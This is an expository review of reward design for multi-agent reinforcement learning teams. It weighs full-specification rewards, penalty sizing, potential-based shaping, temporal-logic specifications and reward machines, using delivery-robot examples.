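# Rewarding the full specification from the start: reward design and hard constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning

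## Rewards, specifications and constraints for a team of learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends the method to several learners in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse or machines on a production line. Engineers want the warehouse robots to finish the job, but also to keep out of each other's way, stay on marked routes and stop when an alarm sounds. The complete list of demands is the team's specification, and someone has to decide how to include it in the training. One obvious proposal is to make every item a term of the reward and switch on all the terms from the first training step. Researchers disagree about whether a team trained this way both follows the rules and works efficiently.

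### One learner

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes an agent's learning as a loop. The agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the state is where the robot stands and which parcels it carries, and an action might be driving forward or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent uses the reward to adjust its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. An episode runs from a starting state to a final state or a step limit.

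The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now adds only about 0.36 to the return. A penalty usually applies at the moment of the violation, while the parcel that the violation helped to deliver may arrive much later. When the delivery does come later, discounting reduces its reward more than the penalty, which favours obeying the rule.

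At the start the agent doesn't know which actions earn reward, so it has to explore. In Q-learning, the ancestor of many algorithms in this field, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s, as Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. After each step it moves the old estimate a little towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Most of the time it picks the action with the highest estimate, and with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Larger problems need a neural network in place of a table of estimates. While exploring, the agent will also try forbidden actions unless something outside the policy stops it.

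### Several learners

Suppose there is now a second robot, and a corridor that fits only one robot at a time. The usual model for this situation is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities and a reward function for each agent. The next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions in that step. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020), a study of specifications and rewards in a simulated factory, adds local observations, which means that each agent sees only part of the state. For example, a robot at one end of the corridor may not see who is waiting at the other. In a cooperative team, all agents can share one reward. Each agent has a local policy that depends on what it has observed, and the local policies together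 form the joint policy.

Suppose robot 2 always waits at the entrance. Robot 1 learns that driving straight in pays. Later robot 2 discovers that waiting wastes time and starts to drive in as well, and what robot 1 has learned is suddenly wrong, although the building has not changed. If both robots can see the whole state, the probabilities that robot 1 faces are

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

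summed over the actions a₂ of robot 2. The policy π₂ sits inside the formula, so every update of robot 2 alters the world in which robot 1 is learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this "moving target problem" with rock-paper-scissors, where the best reply shifts each time the opponent adapts. The mathematical guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes a world with fixed probabilities, and it lapses here.

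A shared reward also makes it hard to assign credit to individual agents. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that gather resources for a common score. One agent walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, and the rise in score reinforces the first agent's mistake. A shared penalty can mislead in the same way, since a robot that drove well loses reward when its partner breaks a rule.

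There are two main ways to train under these conditions. In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that such learners may fail to converge in theory but can do well enough in practice. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm may use information about the whole team, which is usually easy to obtain in a simulator, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. Two examples are value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX. VDN learns one value estimate per agent, and these estimates add up to a value for the team. QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function that still rises whenever an agent's estimate rises. With both methods, each agent keeps its own network after training and can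 use it to choose actions independently.

A single central controller for the whole team would avoid the shifting world, but it needs all the agents' information at every moment, and its number of choices grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each agent has ten actions, N agents have 10^N joint actions. Amato calls centralised training with decentralised execution by far the most popular approach, but notes that it does not always perform best. Methods that use the extra information in a central "critic", a component that estimates how well the team is doing, often perform about as well as their decentralised counterparts and sometimes worse. It is therefore worth checking which training method produced any given result on rewards and constraints.

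### What a specification contains

Ritz and colleagues define a system's specification as its full set of functional and non-functional requirements. A functional requirement states the task, such as delivering all parcels or producing all ordered items. A non-functional requirement concerns how the system does the task, for instance without collisions or machine wear.

The boundary between functional and non-functional requirements is not always clear. Glinz (2007), in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, found that requirements engineers still had no consensus on what "non-functional requirement" means after more than twenty years of using the term. Ritz and colleagues, for example, first list faster production among the non-functional requirements, but when they build their rewards they count the penalty for each time step among the functional terms. It seems most sensible to treat speed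 as part of the task, since a team's performance is usually measured by its speed.

A specification for a team also includes more than the specifications for its individual members. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) treats a specification as a yes-or-no test on behaviour and distinguishes the global test that the designer has in mind from the local tests that individual agents can be trained on. One of its environments resembles the corridor. Two agents start in different rooms and must pass a bottleneck to reach targets on opposite sides. Each agent sees its own position and its nearest target, loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for a target. This reward is complete for an agent acting alone. But when agents prepared separately had to act together, the paper reports marked drops in performance and potentially safety-critical failures, with planning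 algorithms as well as learned policies. A designer who wants to reward "the full specification" therefore has to include the requirements that only arise between agents.

Compliance is the degree to which the trained team follows the specification, unlike the yes-or-no test. It means little without a definition of what is being counted.

### Two meanings of "hard"

A hard constraint usually means a requirement that must hold even if task performance suffers. A soft constraint should rarely be violated, but violations may be traded off against other goals. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with road collisions or voltage limits in a power grid. Soft constraints suit preferences, or violations from which the system can recover, such as briefly and slightly exceeding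 a speed limit.

"Hard" and "soft" also describe the strength of a method's guarantee. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint soft if the algorithm includes it in what it optimises, because the agent can still try every action. They reserve "hard" for guarantees that hold throughout training and operation, and these require prior knowledge of how the system behaves. Between the two they place methods with probabilistic guarantees, which occasionally allow an unsafe action. Amato similarly calls a limit on a policy's expected cost soft, because individual violations remain possible. For example, a team that collides once in every ten episodes meets a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode on average. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, contrast such limits on averages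 with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step, such as a car's minimum distance from obstacles.

Ritz and colleagues use "hard" in a narrower sense. In their simulated factory, an agent that uses the wrong machine, leaves the marked paths or drives into another agent gains nothing, because the item stays unprocessed or the agent stays where it is. They call the rules against these actions soft. Their one hard constraint is that agents must freeze during an emergency signal. It differs from the soft rules because an agent that ignores the signal finishes sooner. This is a target conflict, which occurs when the best joint policy that always obeys a rule earns less from the task alone than the best joint policy overall.

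The two properties are independent. Whether a rule is hard depends on what its owner will tolerate, while a target conflict depends on how the environment works. The two delivery robots illustrate most of the combinations, assuming that a robot that drives into the other fails to move and loses a time step.

| Rule for the robots | What breaking it does for deliveries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Do not bump into the other robot in the corridor | Wastes a step | Already implied by the task |
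| Keep to the right in the wide lobby | Nothing, as both sides are equally quick | Soft, no target conflict |
| Slow down when passing open office doors | Saves a few seconds | Soft, with a target conflict |
| Never drive onto the stairs | Ends the delivery | Hard, and already implied by the task |
| Stop while the fire alarm sounds | Saves the whole length of the alarm | Hard, with a target conflict |

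The task implies a rule if every joint policy that achieves the best task result obeys it. Perfect learners would therefore need no penalty for bumping, though real learners, which have limited training time and explore at random, may still benefit from one. The task does not imply the lobby rule, because only some of the fastest routes obey it. The task reward is the same for all the fastest routes, so even a tiny penalty would lead the robots to choose one that obeys the rule. A tiny penalty is not enough for the alarm rule, because the penalty has to outweigh everything the robots gain by driving on.

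A rule's classification can change even if its wording doesn't. If a robot could get through the corridor sooner by shoving the other one aside, the ban on bumping would become a target conflict. A designer who tests a reward in a forgiving simulator may therefore learn little about how the same rule would work in a real building.

### Three measures and four answers

Comparing ways of training a team requires measuring at least violations, task performance and training time. Ritz and colleagues count violations over all agents and all steps of an episode. A robot that stands in a forbidden zone for ten steps therefore commits ten violations, and a larger team tends to score worse even if each member behaves as well as before. Averages can also hide a rare disaster, so for a hard constraint the useful figure is the number of episodes with at least one violation.

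An evaluation has to measure task performance as well as compliance, because a team can avoid violations by doing nothing. Two robots that wait forever at opposite ends of the corridor never collide, but they never deliver anything either. Ritz and colleagues measure task performance as the number of steps until all agents have finished, where fewer is better.

Training time is the number of episodes or environment steps before the other two measures settle. Slow training in a simulator uses more computation. When the robots learn in the building itself, every violation during training is real, so the total number of violations matters as much as the final rate. All three measures vary between training runs, so repeated runs are necessary. Amato cites a review of 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, a third of which reported no measure of uncertainty.

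The question can now be put precisely. For a given team and specification, how many violations remain, how well does the team do its task, and how long does it take to learn, if the reward contains every requirement at full weight from the first training step? And how do the three figures change when a hard constraint creates a target conflict? Researchers have formulated constraints in many different ways, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, document, but four broad answers cover the choices that a designer faces:

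- Reward everything at once, with a term for each requirement and a fixed penalty weight, the amount of reward that one violation costs. Such extra terms are often a form of reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide or speed up learning and has a potential-based variety that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.
- Start with the task terms and add the constraint terms in stages, later in training.
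- Keep the constraints outside the reward as separate cost totals, each with its own threshold, often with the help of Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights that the algorithm raises while a constraint is violated and lowers while it is met.
- Block forbidden actions with a shield, a component that replaces or forbids an agent's action when it would break a rule.

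## The case for rewarding the full specification from the start

Training pushes an agent towards whatever earns reward, but not towards following rules that the reward leaves out. Suppose the delivery robots earn reward only for delivering parcels, and more for earlier deliveries. They learn to drive past open office doors at full speed, and whether they keep right in the lobby depends on chance events early in training. The obvious remedy is a full-specification reward, which includes every term at full weight from the start. This might also save training time, since Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a badly specified reward can make learning inefficient as well as produce unwanted behaviour.

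A small experiment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) supports both points. In a 4 × 3 grid, an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a fire, and 35% of its moves slip sideways. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The researchers wanted a more cautious agent that, when beside the fire, would pick a safe direction and wait for a slip to carry it onward. They computed a reward under which only the two policies that behave this way are optimal. Over 50 runs, Q-learning quickly found one of the two with this reward. With the usual reward, it learned more slowly and on average ended slightly short of matching them. The comparison overstates the fuller reward's advantage, though, because computing that reward required the grid's exact transition probabilities and a list of the good policies.

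With several agents, there is a further reason to reward the full specification, because restricting single actions might prevent collisions but gives the agents no incentive to coordinate. Ritz and colleagues make this point about agents that must leave through the same exit. Suppose the two robots enter the narrow corridor from opposite ends and meet in the middle. A ban on driving into an occupied space prevents the collision, but both robots then stand there indefinitely. A reward with a penalty for each step and each bump makes standing nose to nose worse than taking turns, so the robots can learn that one of them should wait at the entrance. This argument is strongest against a ban that engineers add after training. If the ban is already in force during training, the step penalty still makes the deadlock worse than taking turns, and the robots can learn to take turns without any penalty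 for bumping.

A fixed reward also removes one source of instability in training. Each robot's value estimates already go out of date whenever the other robot changes its policy. If the designer adds a penalty halfway through training, both robots' estimates become wrong at once, as do the rewards in any stored experience they still learn from. A robot that has spent thousands of episodes learning to race through alarms must then unlearn the habit.

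### What a reward can express

All this assumes that a designer can turn any specification into a reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis states the assumption in its most general form: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a matching reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

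- Completeness: the designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third prospect C does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
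- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ that belongs to that step.

The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. They guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the agent's whole history. Adding the fifth makes possible a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

A hard constraint in the strictest sense violates the continuity axiom. Suppose shift A has twelve deliveries and no violation, shift B has ten deliveries and no violation, and in shift C a robot drives through a fire alarm. An owner who tolerates no risk prefers A to B, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Continuity requires some chance of C at which the owner is indifferent between the gamble and B, and there is none. A limit on an average can violate the independence axiom instead.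 Suppose the rule allows an average of 0.1 violations per shift. Plan D gives 10 deliveries and no violations, and plan E gives 14 deliveries and 0.2 violations, so D is preferred because E breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with plan F, which gives 8 deliveries and no violations, the mixture with D gives 9 deliveries and the mixture with E gives 11. The mixture with E has 0.1 violations, which is within the limit, so the preference flips. Bowling and colleagues use an example with four possible histories to show that constrained problems can break both axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that a reward can encode only goals that rule out incomparable and incommensurable values.

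The axioms don't by themselves rule out using a reward to enforce a hard constraint, because they concern a ranking of all conceivable gambles in any environment. A designer only needs the policy with the highest return in one particular building to never break the rule and otherwise do the task as well as possible. Whether a reward can achieve that depends on the building and on the size of the penalty.

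Even this more modest aim sometimes fails. Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, or as a partial ranking of policies or of trajectories, and for each kind they find cases that no Markov reward can capture. One is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In a simpler example, a robot passes through two doorways, and its owner doesn't mind which side it takes as long as it takes the same side at both. If a reward makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal, then left and right are both best actions at each doorway, so a robot that goes left at the first and right at the second also earns the maximum reward.

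The designer can avoid this by choosing a side in advance or by including the robot's earlier choice in the state. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. A reward that captures the specification in a simulator may therefore not capture it in the real building.

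### Rewards that guide without changing the goal

An agent that earns its first reward only when it delivers a parcel may wander for a long time, so designers often add hints. These can backfire. If a robot earns 1 for each step towards its destination and loses nothing for a step away, it can collect reward forever by driving back and forth. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to give hints without this danger. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for a step from s to s′:

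F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's choices don't affect the starting state s₀.

For example, suppose a robot is three steps from its destination, the potential is minus the number of steps left, and γ is 0.95. If the robot drives straight there, it earns hints of 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, which have a discounted sum of 3. If it first waits for one step, it earns 0.95 × (−3) + 3 = 0.15 for waiting and then 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 for the drive, which also add up to 3. At every step, the hint is larger for moving closer than for waiting, but the discounted sum is the same for every route to the destination.

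Since every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, the best policy stays the best. The change comes from subtracting the average potential of the starting states (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). The order of all the other policies also stays the same (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse that for any added term that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some task reward in which the term makes a wrong policy optimal (restated in *Robusta*, 2021). For episodes that end, later work added the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero at every final state, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential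 may also change during training (described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, 2025).

For a team, the corresponding idea is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own part. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged. As before, shaping shifts each agent's return by a constant whatever anyone does, so it doesn't change what an agent gains by switching policies. Ritz and colleagues credit Devlin and his co-authors with analysing shaping in teams, and conclude from that work that shaping preserves the equilibria but may raise or lower performance.

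Shaping can change performance because a team may have several equilibria. Suppose the two robots earn 10 if both keep right in the lobby, 8 if both keep left and 0 if they disagree. Both conventions are equilibria because neither robot gains by switching alone. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as starting from different value estimates. If the potential is higher along the left wall, both robots will tend to try the left first, and they can settle there and earn 8 instead of 10.

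The theorem also limits what a potential-based term can do. If driving through the alarm earns the highest return without the term, it still does when the term is added. The term can help the robots learn sooner not to bump into each other, which the task already implies, but it cannot enforce a rule that conflicts with the task. Enforcing such a rule requires a penalty that lowers the return of policies that break it relative to those that don't.

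The name "potential" therefore does not show what a term does. Ritz and colleagues build their whole reward from differences of a potential, with no separate task reward. Their potential is a running score that counts finished tasks, steps and violations, so the differences add up to the final score and work as ordinary rewards and penalties. In one scenario, they also set the potential to zero at the end of each episode to keep the theoretical guarantee. Taken literally, this would cancel the entire score and give every joint policy the same return, which the paper does not discuss.

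### How large a penalty must be

A penalty deters a violation if it is larger than what the agent gains by committing it. Suppose a robot that must stop during alarms is one step from its destination when an alarm begins. The alarm lasts ten steps, a delivery earns 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Driving on earns 5 at once, and waiting earns 5 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 2.99. The robot gains about 2.01 by driving on, so the penalty weight has to be higher than that.

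A robot eight steps away is easier to deter. Driving on brings its delivery forward by ten steps, which is worth 5 × (0.95⁷ − 0.95¹⁷) ≈ 1.40, but it is penalised on each of eight steps. After discounting, those penalties total 6.73 times the penalty weight, so any weight above 0.21 is enough. A designer who considered only this robot would choose a weight about a tenth of what the other robot requires. The weight has to be large enough to deter a robot in the most tempting situation that can arise, which the designer may never have thought of.

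The required weight is even larger when risky behavior only sometimes causes a collision. Suppose that taking a blind corner at full speed saves time worth 0.5 in reward and causes a collision once in a hundred times, while driving slowly never causes one. A collision penalty deters speeding only if 0.01 times its weight exceeds 0.5, so the weight must be above 50. A penalty for speeding at blind corners would apply every time, so it would only have to exceed 0.5.

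Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a penalty that works in every state. They assume a single agent in a deterministic environment and a designer who can list the unsafe states. Some other states are irrecoverable, such as when a car is moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The key assumption is that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives the penalty −C at every step.

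The proof compares two extremes. The best that an unsafe action can bring is the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by −C forever. The worst that a safe action can bring, provided the agent stays safe afterwards, is the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The safe action always wins if

[r_max·(1 − γᴴ) − C·γᴴ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ),

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

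If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, C must exceed 0.67 when H is 10 and about 12 when H is 50. C is a penalty applied at every step without end, so a value of 12 is equivalent to a single penalty of about 240. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay before the failure, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

Thomas and colleagues then tested an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate ten steps ahead, and sets C by this formula. On four simulated robots, which had to run forward without falling over or hitting their heads, it matched or beat several safe-learning methods that had no such model, with far fewer violations. The learned model may explain part of that advantage, so a fairer comparison is with a version that had the same kind of model but set C = 0. That version learned about as fast but committed more violations, which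 suggests that the penalty helped, although it did not prevent all violations during training.

The paper's sketch of an extension to random environments is less convincing. It assumes that safe actions eventually fail with probability p and that unsafe ones fail within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for C works only if q·γᴴ is greater than p. But according to the appendix, q cannot be greater than p, and with γ below 1 these conditions cannot both hold.

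Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reach a more general result, again for one controller and an environment without randomness. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. If every state outside it leads to failure within a bounded time, there is a finite threshold p* for the penalty. With any one-off penalty above p*, all optimal policies avoid failure whenever possible and perform the task as well as any policy that obeys the constraint. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory. The result also holds, with a higher threshold, for failures after which the system carries on, such as driving during an alarm.

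The threshold depends on what the agent can earn on the way to failure, the worst outcome of staying safe, and how long failure takes compared with the agent's planning horizon. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per unit while falling off the edge. If the fall and the planning horizon each last one unit, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4. If the fall lasts three units, the threshold rises to about 39. So when one bad state inevitably leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. For example, it is better to penalise the delivery robots for driving over the top step than for landing at the bottom of the stairs.

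The size of the penalty needed depends just as much on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed, including speeds from which it could no longer be saved, they had to raise the penalty to 111. With a reward that discouraged high speeds and use of the thruster, they needed 136. Adding task terms that look helpful may therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

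No reward can represent the preferences of an owner who refuses every gamble, but these results show that in a suitable environment a finite penalty still makes the owner's favourite policy optimal. A fixed penalty can therefore enforce a total ban, but it cannot reliably enforce a limit that allows some violations. Massiani and colleagues describe a system in which a safe action earns nothing and an unsafe one earns 1 but leads to failure, and the owner allows the unsafe action with a probability of at most 0.1. If the penalty is below 10, the best policy always chooses the unsafe action, and if it is above 10, the best policy never does. At exactly 10, every probability of choosing it is equally good.

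For a hard constraint, then, the theory supports penalties more than their reputation as a rough heuristic suggests. Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark on the Safety Gym tasks in which penalty methods outperformed dedicated constrained algorithms such as CPO. But they leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy and the values. Neither paper deals with agents that learn separately and see only part of the state. The proofs would cover a central controller that sees the full state and chooses the joint action, provided the other assumptions hold.

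### The right optimum may be out of reach

A reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to learn from. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how a reward affects learning, and the finite-penalty theorems describe optimal policies, which training may never reach.

Suppose an untrained robot loses 0.1 per step and 2 per bump. While it moves at random in a crowded corridor, it bumps into something on every fifth step, so it loses 0.5 per step on average. If it stands still, it loses only 0.1. Until it makes a delivery, its experience favours standing still, and the less it moves, the less likely it is to discover that deliveries are rewarded. The best policy under this reward is still to deliver parcels carefully, but the robot has to drive clumsily for a long time before it can drive carefully enough to do better than standing still.

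Experiments show this trade-off. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C at different values, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task. The trade-off was more severe in Ritz and colleagues' simulated factory. When the emergency rule conflicted with the task, a team of six agents trained on the full reward learned to obey the rule but failed to finish its work within the 50-step limit.

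A defender of the full-specification reward can reply that the solution is to guide the robot better while keeping every rule. Potential-based shaping rewards could draw it towards its first delivery with every penalty at full weight, without changing which policies are optimal. This works only to the extent that the designer knows which states deserve a high potential. In a team, the shaping rewards could also lead the agents to a worse equilibrium.

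## Specifications written in formal logic and turned into rewards

A designer who writes a full-specification reward by hand has to pick a number for every rule. Each number both defines what the robots should do and guides their learning. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating these roles by having the designer write the specification as a logical formula, from which a program computes the reward. The formula can still cover every requirement from the first training step, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many deliveries offset a collision.

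### Always, eventually, until

The best-known language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "robot 1 is at the door", and adds operators for time:

- "Eventually p" is true of a run if p holds at some step.
- "Always p" is true if p holds at every step.
- "p until q" is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

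The ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not" combine these into longer formulas. For a warehouse robot that must reach location g without touching obstacle o, Jothimurugan and colleagues write "eventually g and always not o".

Such a formula is true or false of a whole run, so training now aims for the policy most likely to satisfy it. A formula can also refer to the past, which a Markov reward can't. If a robot must visit the storeroom and then return, the right move halfway along depends on whether it has already been there, and you can't tell that from its position alone. The rule about passing two doorways on the same side caused the same difficulty.

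### A reward machine for two robots

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states with a starting state, a list of events, and rules that give the next state and a reward for each state and event. A labelling function translates what happens in the environment into these events. The agents choose their actions based on both the environment's state and the machine's state. Over these combined states, the reward again depends only on the latest step, so ordinary learning algorithms still work.

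Suppose that two robots must both reach a door and must never be in the corridor at the same time. Let d₁ mean that robot 1 is at the door, d₂ that robot 2 is at the door, and c that both are in the corridor. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the formula is

eventually d₁ ∧ eventually d₂ ∧ always ¬c.

The machine needs five states: Start, First (only robot 1 has reached the door), Second (only robot 2 has), Done and Failed. A robot can't be in two places at once, so c never coincides with d₁ or d₂. The episode ends at Done.

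| State | Event in this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | d₁ and d₂ together | Done | 1 |
| Start | d₁ alone | First | 0 |
| Start | d₂ alone | Second | 0 |
| Start | c | Failed | 0 |
| Start | none of these | Start | 0 |
| First | d₂ | Done | 1 |
| First | c | Failed | 0 |
| First | anything else | First | 0 |
| Second | d₁ | Done | 1 |
| Second | c | Failed | 0 |
| Second | anything else | Second | 0 |
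| Failed | anything | Failed | 0 |

If robot 1 drives through the door while robot 2 waits, the machine moves from Start to First. When robot 2 follows, the machine moves to Done and gives a reward of 1. If robot 2 enters while robot 1 is still inside, the machine moves to Failed and stays there, so later arrivals at the door bring no reward.

The collision carries no penalty. Varricchione and colleagues use the same rewards for tasks of the form "keep one thing true until another happens", and they admit that this looks counterintuitive. Without a penalty, the undiscounted expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula. A penalty of 1 for breaking the rule would break this equality. A plan that succeeds in 60% of runs and breaks the rule in the other 40% would score 0.2, while a plan that succeeds in 30% and otherwise runs out of time would score 0.3, although it satisfies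 the formula half as often.

For a hard constraint, this has a large advantage over a sum of rewards and penalties. Breaking the rule forfeits the whole reward, so a plan that is certain to break it can never earn more than one that obeys it, however much time the violation saves. The designer also doesn't have to choose a penalty weight. But sharing a corridor loses no more reward than arriving late, so the robots will prefer a plan that succeeds in 60% of runs and breaks the rule in 40% to one that never breaks the rule and finishes on time in half of its runs. An owner who regards the rule as hard would prefer the second plan. Once the machine is in Failed, the robots also lose nothing by breaking the rule again, so it makes sense to end training episodes at the first violation.

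### From one payment to a stream of payments

The reward is sparse because only three transitions in the table give a nonzero reward. An untrained pair of robots may go through hundreds of episodes without making any of these transitions, and all those episodes return zero. An episode in which robot 2 stops one step short of the door gets the same return as one that fails immediately.

Quantitative monitors replace true and false with degrees of truth. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives each basic statement a value between 0 and 1 and computes the value of the formula from these. "Not p" has the value 1 minus that of p, and "p and q" has the smaller of the two values. "Eventually p" has the highest value that p has reached so far, and "always p" the lowest. The monitor stores these numbers and, at every step, outputs a reward equal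 to the formula's current value times a weight.

In the corridor example, a designer could let the value of d₁ fall by 0.1 for every step between robot 1 and the door. If robot 1 has come within four steps, robot 2 within seven, and they have never shared the corridor, the formula has the value min(0.6, 0.3, 1) = 0.3. The robots now receive a signal long before they finish. But because "and" takes the minimum, only robot 2 can raise the value, and robot 1 would earn nothing extra even if it drove to the door.

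Unlike potential-based shaping, rewards of this kind can also change which policy is best. If the episode ends when both robots are at the door, a robot that stops one step short collects 0.9 at every step for as long as the episode lasts, whereas finishing earns a reward of 1 only once.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested their monitors on twelve standard single-agent tasks. They trained agents with either the task's original reward, a true-or-false monitor or a quantitative monitor, and scored them all on a measure of task completion hidden from the agents. The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one on eleven tasks. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, average completion over training was 4.84% with the true-or-false monitor and 94.77% with the quantitative one. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where the true-or-false monitor reached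 62.16% and the quantitative one 58.96%. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that straight-line distances in such grids ignore obstacles and can draw the agent towards the wrong area.

The hand-written rewards did better than the quantitative monitors on nine of the twelve tasks, including two of the three designed to test safety. On one of these, Island Navigation, the hand-written reward reached 96.81% and the monitor 76.72%. Part of the gap may arise because the monitors used only what the agent could observe, while some hand-written rewards use more. Still, the designer had to choose a scale for every basic statement and a weight for every formula. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, for example, staying balanced has weight 4 and staying at the target position has weight 2. Much of the hand-tuning that the formula was supposed to remove is therefore still needed when the reward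 has to be dense.

One rule in the method does protect constraints. The program can tell from a formula's form whether it only forbids things. Once the agent violates such a formula, the program blocks the rewards from all the others for the rest of the run, so extra progress on the task can't make up for the violation.

### Splitting a team's task into individual ones

When agents learn together from a single reward machine for the whole team, each agent's environment still changes as the others learn, and it is still unclear how much each agent contributed to the reward. In 2021, Neary and colleagues proposed avoiding these problems by projecting the team's machine onto the events that each agent can observe, which gives every agent a smaller machine. If the smaller machines together behave like the original, each agent can train alone on its own part of the task. Varricchione and colleagues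 describe and build on this method.

In one of their test tasks, for example, three agents move through a 10 × 10 grid in which coloured walls block the way. Agent 1 presses a yellow button that lets agent 2 through, agent 2 presses a green one that lets agent 3 through, and agents 2 and 3 must then stand on a red button together so that agent 1 can reach the goal. Agent 1's machine contains only the yellow button, the red button and the goal.

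Varricchione and colleagues prove how success in the parts bears on success of the whole. If Vᵢ is the probability that agent i completes its part when all of them act together, the team's probability V satisfies

max{0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, Vₙ}.

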